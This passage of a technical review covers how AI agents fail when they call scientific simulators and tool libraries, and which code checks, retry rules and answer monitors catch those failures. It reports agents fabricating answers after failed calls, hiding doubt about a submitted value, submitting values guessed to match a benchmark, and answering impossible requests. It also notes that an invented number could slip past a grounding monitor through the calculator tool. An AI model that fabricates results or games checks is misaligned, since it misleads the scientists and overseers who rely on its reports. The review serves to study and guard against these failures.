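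The agent noted in its reasoning that negative ions need diffuse functions, but by then it had used up its computing time. It submitted −12.72 without mentioning its doubt, because the task required only a number. A chemist can test a basis set in advance by calculating the energy needed to remove the ion's extra electron and comparing it with the measured value.

### Correct checks that agents overruled

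In another task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from its spectra. A tool reported that the agent's preferred structure did not match the molecule's known formula. The agent still ranked that structure first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a candidate with the correct formula second. A mismatched formula rules a structure out, however plausible it looks. Comparing two formulas takes no judgement, so code could do it and reject any submission whose first structure has the wrong formula.

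An agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash also discarded a correct result. It had to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein during a simulation. In such simulations, atoms that leave one side of the box re-enter on the other, so a protein that crosses the edge can appear to be in two pieces. The agent corrected for this and got movements of up to 0.23 nanometres. It then submitted the uncorrected values, which reached 2.27 nanometres, because it guessed that the benchmark's reference answer might not include the correction. The reference did include it, and the agent scored zero.

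Agents also often failed to report that a task was impossible. Liu and colleagues included seven requests for molecules that cannot exist as specified, and the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts.

### Leaving the calculations to fixed code

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, built an agent system around GEOS, a simulator of fluid flow and rock deformation underground. Their test problems concern the storage of carbon dioxide in deep rock. They designed the system around four ways in which language models fail when they write or correct simulation inputs:

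- The simulator can't read part of the input.
- Each part of the input is valid, but the parts contradict each other or the user's request.
- A correction damages something that was working.
- The simulation completes, and nobody notices that the setup was wrong.

The language model interprets the request, writes the parts of the input that the developers have no rule for, and diagnoses unfamiliar errors. Deterministic code converts units, calculates starting conditions and well settings, runs GEOS, and checks the results.

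Starting pressure shows why calculation suits code better. In rock filled with still brine, pressure rises with depth according to

p = p₀ + ρgh

where p₀ is the pressure at the top, ρ the density of the brine, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the depth. With a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure 2,000 metres below a surface at atmospheric pressure is about 19.7 megapascals. One of the test requests required the pressure in the injection well to stay below 1.2 times the starting pressure, which in this example is 23.7. A language model that estimates either value may produce an input that looks reasonable and breaks the requirement. The code calculates both from the density that the simulation itself uses.

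Taverniers and colleagues measured the effect of each component by running 80 attempts on two problems, one with a rising plume of carbon dioxide and one with an injection well and a production well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the inputs. The system accepted a simulation only if the run completed, passed the physical checks and matched the request. Each row of the table adds a component to the setup in the row above.

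| Configuration | Inputs with valid structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Code that repairs the input's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Code that calculates physical values | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation alone, agents wrote GEOS inputs that had a valid structure, but none of the simulations was acceptable. Documentation had helped far more with CAMB, where most tasks needed only the right function calls. The GEOS problems also needed values that depend on the specific request and so aren't in any documentation. Without the code that calculates these values, agents set the wrong starting pressure and temperature in all ten plume attempts.

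Repairing the structure also mattered, although the table doesn't show this. When the researchers reran 20 saved inputs with the calculated values but without the structural repairs, the system accepted only nine. The other 11 runs all stopped before the first time step, so these failures were at least obvious.

The score of 20 out of 20 comes from two problems that Taverniers and colleagues also used while developing their rules, so it doesn't show how the system would do on a new kind of problem. Extending the system means writing new rules. A separate test used OpenFOAM, a fluid flow simulator, with no example files to copy. In that test, adding rules raised the success rate from 10% to 50% on one problem and from 10% to 60% on another.

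### Why a repair needs limits

An agent that has to remove an error can delete whatever caused it. This happened while Taverniers and colleagues were developing their system. The simulator GEOS had warned about events, the input entries that tell it what to do and when. Regenerating the whole file removed the warnings, but also the event that drove the solver, so GEOS exited without taking any time steps.

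If an agent deletes all the time steps from a run, the user can easily spot it, but other deletions would be harder to spot. Suppose a user wants to know whether injecting carbon dioxide will make a nearby fault slip, and the fault calculation keeps failing. If the agent removes the fault, the simulation finishes, conserves mass and shows no slipping. The user may read this as evidence that the site is safe.

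The system therefore restricts what a repair may change. If the developers have written a correction for the error, the code applies it. Otherwise the language model may propose an edit. When the user has supplied the original input, the edit must follow these rules:

- It must name the exact setting or element that it changes.
- It may add an element only inside one that already exists.
- It may delete an element only if nothing else in the input refers to it.

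The code applies the edit to a copy, then checks the copy's structure, its physical values and whether the required content is still there. If the copy fails a check, the current input stays unchanged. When the system reaches its limit on attempts, it passes the problem to a person.

The rules are looser when the language model wrote the original input, because it may revise the whole file. A check rejects the revision if it removes a type of solver or all the wells. Deleting one of two wells would pass that check, so a later comparison with the request would have to catch it.

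To test the repairs, the researchers broke three working inputs in known ways, such as by removing a table of material properties. Without repair, all three runs stopped. The language model fixed each input with one edit, and the repaired simulations passed every check. One of them matched the original in all 495 comparisons of pressure, stress and displacement. The system also left two intact inputs unchanged. But the researchers had chosen defects that their system was already built to repair, so the results are evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often it would work in practice.

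### Physically valid answers to a different question

A simulation can obey every physical law and still not be the one the user asked for. In one of the GEOS problems, the request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. The requested total is

2 × 86,400 × 1,460 = 252,288,000 kilograms

The language model instead wrote inputs that injected 5 or 10 kilograms per second and didn't stop on time. At 10 kilograms per second for all 3,650 days, the total would be 12.5 times too large. The mass-conservation check passed because it compared the carbon dioxide in the rock with the amount the simulation had injected. Taverniers and colleagues added code that builds the schedule and checks that compare it with the request. Five new runs then passed.

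They also put seven errors into a valid input, one at a time, and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Four errors stopped GEOS at the start. The physical checks after the run caught a fifth, a porosity of 1.8 (porosity is the empty share of the rock, so it can't exceed 1). The other two runs finished and passed those checks. One of them had a negative density for the solid rock, which was missed because the density check covered only the fluid.

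In the other, the caprock, the layer that is supposed to keep the carbon dioxide in, was as permeable as the storage layer below it. The results matched those of the correct simulation over the period it covered, but they might not over a longer period, and whether the caprock holds is one of the main things a storage simulation has to show. The wrong value was reasonable for rock in general, so only comparing the input with the request layer by layer could reveal the error. One of the system's own checks only tests whether a permeability within a factor of 12 of the requested one appears anywhere in the input, so it would pass if two layers had swapped values.

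The researchers tested whether a language model could compare an input with a request in ordinary words. They used 12 pairs of inputs, each with one valid version and one that contradicted the request. The language model found all 12 contradictions, but approved only one of the 12 valid inputs and sent the other 11 to a person. The researchers left it out of the system.

### Typed tools

Another approach is to stop the language model from writing inputs or code. It can only call typed tools, which have fixed names and declare what kind of value each parameter takes. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for ParaView, a program for analysing and displaying simulation results. The language model chooses from 38 tools, including one that measures airflow close to a wing. It can also consult an ontology,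 here a small file in which an expert has recorded which quantities reveal which phenomena and what the results mean.

Preventing a language model from writing its own commands stops it from running invented ones, and a tool can reject text where it needs a number, but neither safeguard catches a wrong value of the right type. In one trial, the language model passed the field name "Pressure" to a tool, but the field was named "p" in the data file. Because both names are text, the tool accepted the call and returned nothing. Accepting only the names in the loaded file would have prevented this error.

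Type checks also can't detect whether an analysis suits the question. To find the main features of the pressure around a wing, an analyst should first smooth away small irregularities caused by the simulation's grid. Lee and colleagues' tool found 342 peaks, dips and other critical points in the raw field, but 213 after smoothing. An agent that skips the smoothing still makes a valid call, but it may describe more than a hundred artefacts as features of the flow.

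GPT-4o-mini chose among the same tools about equally well with and without the ontology, so the experiment doesn't support Lee and colleagues' claim that the ontology makes a wrong choice of analysis less likely. The ontology did help the language model interpret results. On 34 questions, accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.91 when the prompt contained the one relevant fact, but only to 0.56 when it contained the whole ontology. For example, a shape factor (a number that describes the flow near a surface) above 3 indicates that the flow has separated from the surface, which can precede a stall. Without help, the language model called such flow turbulent.

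The claim that typed tools remove whole classes of error is a sound argument from their design, but Lee and colleagues didn't run typed tools and generated scripts on the same tasks, so they didn't measure how many wrong final results the tools prevent. Taverniers and colleagues did count accepted simulations with and without their safeguards, though on problems they had used in development. Rawat and Flek, Liu and colleagues, and Holbrook and colleagues measured how often agents or language models go wrong, but of these three groups only Holbrook and colleagues built a remedy. They gave two language models their automatic checks to use while writing scripts, and five of six scripts were fully correct, including on the niobium task, though six scripts are too few to conclude much more.

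### Physical checks on a finished run

Four kinds of check apply to most simulations, and code can run all of them.

- Units: compare sizes and amounts with known values. In one *Crucible* task, a conversion program made a simulation box about 65 nanometres wide when it should have been 6.5. The simulator's preparation step accepted the box, and the agent found the error only because the simulation ran out of memory. On a larger computer, it might have run without complaint.
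- Conservation: what flows in, minus what flows out, must equal the change in what is inside. The amount should also match the request. In a simulation with three faults, Taverniers and colleagues asked for 60 million kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the final amount was within 0.4 kilograms of that.
- Convergence: repeat the run with a smaller time step or a finer grid, and see whether the answer changes. When the researchers raised the initial time step of one simulation from about 17 minutes to 11.6 days and switched off a feature that stabilises the solver, the run completed and passed every physical check. Its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%.
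- Limiting cases: test the simulator on a simplified problem with a known answer. For a column of wet soil under a load, a formula gives the exact pressure at every moment, and GEOS came within 0.34% of it at the finest settings tested. Known behaviour in part of the range works too. Gravitational lensing produces B-modes whose C_ℓ is nearly constant between ℓ = 10 and ℓ = 100. If an agent saves D_ℓ by mistake, the values rise about 92-fold over the same range.

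## A library of biology tools: information lost between the tool and the agent

A check on a finished run can only use the information that reaches the agent or the code around it. An audit by Singh and colleagues, published in September 2026, traced where such information gets lost in ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools for AI agents. Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard develops the library. *From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025) described ToolUniverse as a standard way for language models to use more than 600 machine learning models, databases and simulators. It now offers more than 1,000 tools.

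Most of the 15 resources that Singh and colleagues examined in detail are databases rather than domain models. But ToolUniverse also contains domain models. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.3.1*, for example, lists the addition of Enformer and Borzoi, which predict gene activity from DNA. An agent reaches both kinds of resource through wrappers, and a wrapper can drop a model's error estimate as easily as a database field. The audit doesn't show how often this happens with domain models. The closest case is AMPSphere, a database of predictions made by a model.

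### Seven places where information gets lost

A result passes through four stages. The tool is the underlying resource, which a scientist normally uses through its website. Its application programming interface (API) lets other programs query it, but often offers less than the website. The wrapper passes the API's response to the agent, which interprets it. Singh and colleagues divide the failures along this chain into seven groups.

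| Place | What goes wrong | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The resource lacks the information or blurs it | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| API, feature missing | The website has a feature that the API lacks | ChIP-Atlas can compare protein binding between samples only on its website |
| API, part missing | The API omits some fields or filters | BiGG, a collection of metabolic models, gives no organism for one model, although its website does |
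| Wrapper, feature missing | The API has a feature that no wrapper offers | No wrapper gave the total number of entries in AMPSphere |
| Wrapper, part missing | The wrapper drops fields that the API returned | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a genome database, dropped the scores for completeness and contamination |
| Agent, unusable output | The output arrives in a form the agent can't use | A response is too long for the backbone model (no confirmed cases) |
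| Agent, misreading | The agent misinterprets usable output | The agent misread the rule for a complete pathway in KEGG, a database of biological pathways |

An agent that looks for a missing feature will find no tool, but the failure can become silent if the agent improvises a substitute, as happened with KEGG. No tool calculated whether a pathway was complete, so the agent worked it out from the pathway's definition. Suppose gene A or B can perform the first of two steps, and gene C or D the second. An organism with A and C has the complete pathway, but one with only A and B can't perform the second step. The agent understood that the genes within a step were alternatives, but concluded that a missing gene within a step never matters, which is wrong when all the alternatives are missing too.

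### How the audit found failures

Singh and colleagues randomly sampled 63 resources from ToolUniverse. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash read their documentation, release notes and reported bugs, and looked for places where information might get lost, such as a difference between a website and its API. It then wrote a test query for each suspected failure.

A second agent, running on the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answered the queries with ToolUniverse. The queries didn't hint that anything might be missing. One asked for the disorder score of each residue in a protein, what the scores implied about the whole protein, and a list of the fields the tool returned. The researchers ran four more queries if the first run showed the suspected failure, and two more if it didn't. The first agent judged the results. Two of the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases from 15 resources by hand,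 repeating the calls to the APIs and to ToolUniverse.

The researchers confirmed 91 failures, 52 of them at the API and 25 in the wrappers. The other 14 include limitations of the tools, misreadings by the agent and three failures that they couldn't classify. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking (20).

The 91 failures make up 46% of the test cases. Every test case began as a suspected failure, so 46% is the share of suspicions that were confirmed, not a failure rate. Singh and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of how they chose the 15 resources, saying in one place that they picked them because the documentation pointed to candidate failures and in another that they picked them at random. These gaps might affect ordinary questions much less often.

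The small number of misreadings should be interpreted with similar caution. Comparing documents is good for finding missing fields but poor for finding errors of reasoning, and most of the queries concerned a single tool. But the agent used a small language model, and a larger one might misread less. A larger model would still not receive a field that the wrapper had dropped, so the API and wrapper failures depend less on the choice of agent.

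The division of losses by where they occurred is also approximate. The audit lists KEGG's pathway-mapping functions as missing from the API in one passage and from the wrapper in another. It also attributes a missing field to misreading by the agent, although the wrapper for CryoET, a microscopy database, had left the field out.

### A capped list reported as complete

The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) holds more than 61,000 entries on the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological objects. According to the wrappers' documentation, Zitnik Lab's *Emdb Tools*, a search returned 10 results by default and at most 1,000, with no setting for requesting the next batch.

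Suppose that 4,000 EMDB entries match the word "ribosome" (an invented number) and a user asks how many there are. The agent requests as many as it can, and the wrapper returns 1,000 with the status "success". The agent counts them and reports that EMDB has 1,000 ribosome entries. Every record is genuine, and the error appears only when the agent reports the number it received as the total. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification.

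How much harm the cap does depends on the claim. The count in this example is a quarter of the true number. An average, such as the typical resolution of the structures, will be about right if the first 1,000 entries resemble the rest. If the newest entries come first, it will probably be too favourable, because microscopes have improved. Claims of absence are the most fragile. If only one of the 4,000 entries comes from a particular species and is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the chance that the agent doesn't receive it is

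1 − 1,000/4,000 = 75%

The agent may then report that nobody has deposited such a structure. Repeating the search probably won't reveal the error, but a simple rule in the wrapper could reveal it by flagging any list whose length equals the limit.

According to a comment in Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.emdb_tool*, the wrapper used to drop the agent's requested result limit without an error, so requests for 2 results and for 10 both returned the same 10. An agent that asked for 1,000 would also have received 10, and in the example it would have had a 99.75% chance of missing the one relevant entry.

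### A prediction that loses its probability

AMPSphere lists 863,498 microbial peptides (short proteins) that may kill other microbes. The model Macrel predicted from their sequences that they are antimicrobial, but nobody has tested most of them in a laboratory. AMPSphere's website shows probabilities for antimicrobial activity and for hemolytic activity, the destruction of red blood cells, which can make a peptide unsafe as a drug. The audit found that the agent received neither probability.

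Without these numbers, the agent knows only that a peptide is in a catalogue of antimicrobial peptides, so it can easily report as fact that the peptide is antimicrobial, when this is only a prediction with a stated probability. The first entry in the catalogue has a Macrel score of 0.604. If the scores were well-calibrated probabilities and a laboratory made 20 peptides with that score, about 12 would work. With a score of 0.95, about 19 would. An agent that sees no scores can't choose the better group or warn the laboratory how many failures to expect.

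Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about where the probabilities were lost. Their main text attributes the loss to the API, but an appendix lists the antimicrobial scores as available from the API and missing from the wrapper. The appendix appears to be right about those scores, because Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.ampsphere_tool* now retrieves them from the API. The code includes no hemolysis score, so that score may be missing from the API itself. This matters because ToolUniverse's developers can fix a wrapper, but only AMPSphere's maintainers can add a field to its API.

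### What the developers have changed

The ToolUniverse developers don't appear to have published a reply to the audit, but their current code fixes several of the gaps it describes. The Zitnik Lab wrapper for EMDB now reports how many entries it returned, how many exist, whether more remain and where the next batch starts. It returns at most 100 entries per call, fewer than the old limit, but an agent can now collect the rest.

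One of its new fields, which marks a result as complete, could still confuse an agent because it is true only if a single call returned everything. With 250 matches, an agent that collects all three batches will see "false" each time. To confirm that it has the whole set, it has to add up the batches and compare the sum with the total.

For AMPSphere, Zitnik Lab added the catalogue totals and a tool that returns scores from seven predictors, including Macrel. The scores can differ a lot. For the peptide that Macrel scores at 0.604, another predictor, APIN, gives 1.0. According to the tool's notes, the scores should not be averaged because the predictors use different scales. The tool also counts how many scores exceed 0.5, but applying the same cutoff to different scales is a problem for the same reason. The notes describe the predictors as independent, but they may share errors, as chest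 X-ray models can, if they were trained on many of the same known peptides.

Another new tool lists the samples in which researchers have found a peptide. An older tool returned five of the 15,523 such records for one peptide. The new tool returns records in batches and includes the total number of records with each batch.

It is unclear whether the audit prompted any of this. Neither the code nor the project description in Glama's *tooluniverse*, a page in a directory of tools for agents, mentions it. The developers were also fixing silent failures earlier. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.6* lists a fix for drug side effect tools that returned nothing, without an error, when given an unknown parameter.

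The developers also test their tools every week against the live APIs and highlight new failures, according to NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.4*. A test for new failures can miss a field that the wrapper has never passed on, because nothing changes from week to week. A program could find such fields by listing every field that is in the API's raw response but not in the wrapper's output. This could have caught the genome quality scores missing from BV-BRC. It wouldn't find information missing from the API itself, which requires comparing the API with the website.

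### A result format for domain models

Singh and colleagues recommend that wrappers state their limits in machine-readable form, and that these stay attached to the result up to the final answer. They don't define or test a format. For a domain model, the format would need to include fields for the value, its unit and uncertainty, the model's version and applicability domain, how many records were available and how many were returned, and any warnings.

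The table shows an invented call before and after such a change. An agent has sent 50 molecules to a model that predicts how well they dissolve in water. The table gives the result for one molecule, then the information about the whole batch.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Unit | – | log₁₀ of moles per litre |
| Uncertainty | – | 90% interval from −4.1 to −2.3, valid only inside the domain |
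| Model version | – | 2.1 |
| Applicability domain | – | Outside: similarity to the nearest training molecule is 0.31, and the minimum is 0.50 |
| Records | 47 values | 47 returned, 50 submitted |
| Warnings | – | Model can't read metal atoms; molecules 8, 21 and 40 have no prediction; use another method for these |

With only the left-hand result, an agent might report that the molecule's solubility is −3.2 and that it has tested the whole batch. Without the unit, it might also assume that the logarithm refers to grams per litre rather than moles per litre. For a molecule with a molar mass of 300 grams per mole, its estimate would then be 300 times too low. The interval matters because the scale is logarithmic. In a range from −4.1 to −2.3, the highest solubility is 10^1.8, or about 63, times the lowest.

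The agent also needs to read the fields together. This molecule is outside the applicability domain, so the agent shouldn't rely on the 90% interval, which came from errors on more familiar molecules. The version number lets someone repeat the prediction later or find results that came from a faulty release. Singh and colleagues found that the API for InterPro, which sorts proteins into families, doesn't report which version of its analysis program produced a match.

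A tool should also report why a field is empty. In the audit, the wrapper for ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, returned "success" and an empty list of outcomes for a study without posted results. The website shows that no results have been posted, but the wrapper's output didn't include this. AMPSphere's quality checks avoid this ambiguity by recording each result as "Passed", "Failed" or "Not tested". A domain model without an uncertainty estimate could likewise return "not estimated", so that the agent doesn't take a missing error bar to mean that the result is precise.

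Wrapper developers can add units, versions and record counts themselves, but uncertainty estimates and the applicability domain usually have to come from the people who built the model.

Even a complete result helps only if the agent acts on it. A warning alone did not help in Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests, so a warning should include the next step, as the new EMDB wrapper does by giving the start of the next batch. Code could enforce some of the simpler fields, for example by withholding any prediction marked as outside the domain, or by stopping an agent from reporting a total before it has collected all the records.

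## Failed and partial calls: retries, fabricated answers and checks on the final answer

Code that holds back incomplete results also has to handle calls that return an error. The right response depends on whether the error is temporary, permanent or caused by the input. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) lists common errors from web services with a response to each. The table sorts some of these errors into the three classes and adds examples for domain models.

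| Class | Web service | Domain model | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Timeout, too many requests (code 429), service unavailable (503) | All graphics processors are busy | Wait, then repeat the call |
| Permanent | Invalid credentials (401), no permission (403) | The model doesn't support metals, and the molecule contains one | Stop or switch to another tool, and report it |
| Caused by the input | Malformed request (400) | The protein sequence contains a digit | Correct the input, then call again |

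An error code doesn't always show whether a retry could help. Code 500 means only that something went wrong on the server. Vuddanti and colleagues recommend giving up after three or four attempts, which suits an overloaded server. But a structure predictor that runs out of memory on a very long protein may also return 500, and it will do so on every attempt. To find the cause, the wrapper can submit a short protein that has worked before. If that call succeeds, the long protein is probably the problem, and more retries won't help.

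### Retries, timeouts and circuit breakers

Microsoft (2026) warns that immediate, endless retries can turn a brief fault into a wider outage. With exponential backoff, the wrapper waits twice as long after each failure. If the first delay is b seconds, the delay before retry k is

b × 2^(k−1)

so with b = 1 the wrapper waits 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. It should also vary each delay at random (jitter), so that calls that failed together don't all return together. This matters for an agent that sends 50 molecules at once.

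Retries need a limit because each one adds less to the chance of success. If every retry has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n retries succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 87.5% for three retries and 96.9% for five. The fifth retry adds only about 3 points and requires a wait of 16 seconds. For a permanent error, the chance stays at zero. Attempts also multiply if both the agent and the wrapper retry. If the agent makes the same call four times and the wrapper makes four attempts each time, the domain model receives 16 requests. Letting the wrapper handle temporary errors is simpler, especially as an agent may have no way to wait.

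*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Agents completed the task in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, but in 75 of 80 with rate limits, the errors a service returns when it has received too many requests. Some agents gave up instead of retrying. The difference is only four runs, and the agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models.

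Agents did not recover from faults more reliably when they reflected on their failures. Those that only acted and read the result recovered from 38 of 47 faults, using 1.2 extra calls per fault. Those that also reflected recovered from 35 of 52, using 1.8 extra calls per fault. The difference in recovery rates could be due to chance.

A timeout is the longest a caller will wait for a response. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends separate timeouts and retry rules for each tool. A single domain model may need several timeouts, because a calculation on a large protein takes much longer than one on a small protein. If a calculation needs 40 minutes and the timeout is 30, every attempt fails, and four attempts take two hours.

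A calculation may also still be running after a timeout, so a retry may start a second copy and waste computing time. If the tool orders a chemical from a laboratory, a retry may order it twice. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* therefore recommends retries for idempotent services, where repeating a request has the same effect as sending it once. For long calculations, a wrapper can immediately return a job number that the agent uses to check whether the job has finished.

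A circuit breaker stops calls to a tool that keeps failing. In Microsoft's definition, once a set number of requests have failed, new ones are rejected immediately, which gives the service time to recover. AWS suggests, for example, blocking a tool if half of its calls fail within 60 seconds or if five in a row time out, then trying it again after 30 seconds. A circuit breaker for a domain model should ignore errors caused by the input. Otherwise, an agent that submits a batch of unsupported molecules could block a working model for everyone else.

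### What the Model Context Protocol passes on

*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification that covers tool calls, distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means that the server failed or that the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means that the tool received the request but couldn't complete it, for example because a value was out of range. The tool then returns an ordinary result with an explanation and the field `isError` set to true.

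Whether a failure is reported as a protocol error or a tool execution error affects what the agent can learn about it. The specification advises clients, the programs that connect agents to tools, to pass tool execution errors to the language model, but passing on protocol errors is optional. The developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, treats protocol errors as never reaching the model. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* therefore reclassified invalid inputs as tool execution errors, so that the model can see and correct them.

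A useful error message gives the agent the information it needs to correct its call. In one example from the developer documentation, an agent requests a note that doesn't exist, and the tool returns the names of the available notes. A solubility model could similarly return "Platinum is not supported. Supported elements: H, C, N, O, S".

The isError field is either true or false, so it can't describe a call that partly worked. If a model returns predictions for 47 of 50 molecules, "false" makes the call look like a full success, while "true" may lead the agent to discard the 47 good predictions. Another field, resultType, usually has the value "complete". This means that the tool needs no more input from the client, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the data are complete.

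Developers can instead use an output schema, which lists the fields a result must contain. If the schema requires the number of molecules submitted and the number of predictions returned, as in the result format described earlier, a client can reject any result that omits either one. This check doesn't test whether the predictions are right.

### Falling back to another domain model

AWS also recommends fallback chains, in which an agent switches to a second tool if the first fails, then to a reduced service, and finally to a person. Switching tools works well when both are copies of the same database, but AWS's guidance doesn't mention that two domain models predicting the same property may differ in accuracy, applicability domain and even what their numbers mean.

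Suppose an agent compares the stability of two crystal forms of a compound (the numbers are invented). Potential A gives −5.20 eV per atom for the first form but times out on the second. The wrapper falls back to potential B, which gives −5.05 for the second form, so the first appears more stable by 0.15. But if the potentials use different baselines, and B's energies are 0.20 higher than A's for every structure, A would have given −5.25 for the second form, making that form more stable. The agent would then rank the two forms incorrectly even though both potentials worked correctly.

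The agent should rerun both forms with potential B before comparing them. It should also tell the user which model produced the result and why it switched. A prediction interval based on A's past errors doesn't apply to B, so the wrapper has to replace or remove it.

### Which errors lead to fabricated answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* measured how agents respond to failed calls in RetryRealistic, a test environment with 30 tasks and eight tools. The tools read and write files, run commands, query databases, request data from a web server and do arithmetic. None of them is a domain model. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven depending on the task, and each task has an alternative route to the answer.

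The researchers tested nine types of fault. Three were temporary, and each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six persisted no matter how often the agent repeated the call. Agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault, but in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it.

A language model compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted an answer as fabricated if it gave a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it gave no result. Two other language models graded a sample of 216 runs in the same way and agreed on 94% of them, but they agreed on only 67% when naming the agent's behaviour, such as "retry loop".

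| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
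| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

With partial data, agents fabricated an answer about as often as they gave a correct one. The true fabrication rate is probably higher than 38.3%, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. When permission was denied, agents mostly reported that they had no answer. They rarely solved these tasks, because the researchers had stopped them from changing file permissions. Without that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

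Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 had the highest share of correct answers (67.6%) and the lowest fabrication rate (5.5%). Llama-3.1-8B did worst on both measures, at 18.9% and 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0%). Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

The researchers conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the language model. Their data support this, but neither factor explains much, since the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the language model for 3.8%. The "fabricated" category also includes ordinary mistakes, such as adding up correct numbers wrongly. Results from the 360 runs without a fault would show how common these mistakes are, but the paper doesn't include them.

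### Accepting faulty data at first contact

The evidence suggests that agents more often accept faulty data the first time they receive it than fabricate after several failed retries, when they are running out of steps. The researchers call this early acceptance silent ingestion. In 91% of the runs where a call returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated that call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

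One experiment kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it reported that the data were unavailable. Returning misleading partial data instead of reporting that the data were unavailable therefore raised the fabrication rate by about 19 percentage points.

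Agents fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call three or more times and in 20.7% when they retried at most once, but this comparison is less convincing. A call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so nearly all 324 partial-data runs count as having at most one retry. Without them, the published percentages imply a fabrication rate of about 15% for runs with at most one retry. Agents that retry may also be more careful in general.

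Reasoning before each action helped agents notice problems. Without it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate with partial data went from 38% to 40%, since agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed.

These results probably carry over to domain models when part of the output is missing. A simulation that stops after 5 of 50 nanoseconds still gives an average temperature, and a program that searches for a molecule's most stable shape may return the last shape it tried if it reaches its step limit. In both cases, the agent receives plausible data and no error message.

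The rates of correct recovery are less likely to carry over to agents that call domain models, because every RetryRealistic task had another route to the answer and a domain model may have no alternative. A domain model can also return a complete but wrong prediction, and none of the nine faults represents that case.

### A monitor for the final answer

The researchers also built a monitor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each of the agent's steps and can intervene up to five times, for example to stop a series of pointless retries. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies four checks:

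- **Grounding:** code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tools' outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
- **Restatement:** if the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
- **Recomputation:** if the answer is a sum, average or count, code calculates it again from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any output.
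- **Drift:** a language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

If the monitor rejects an answer, the agent receives feedback on what to fix and can revise the answer once. Most checks use code because an earlier version, which used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The grounding check rejects an answer only if none of its values appears in a tool's output, so an answer with one real value and one invented value passes. An agent could also get an invented number past the check by entering it into the calculator, because the number would then appear in a tool's output. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

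With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift check, correct answers were 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%. Correct answers rose by more than 20 percentage points for both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its correct answers fell by 5.7 points, perhaps partly because the recomputation check sometimes rejected correct results, such as a total converted to another unit.

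The experiments don't separate the effect of the four checks from that of the monitor's advice during the task, so some of the gain may come from a stronger language model guiding a weaker one.

### Why recomputation misses incomplete data

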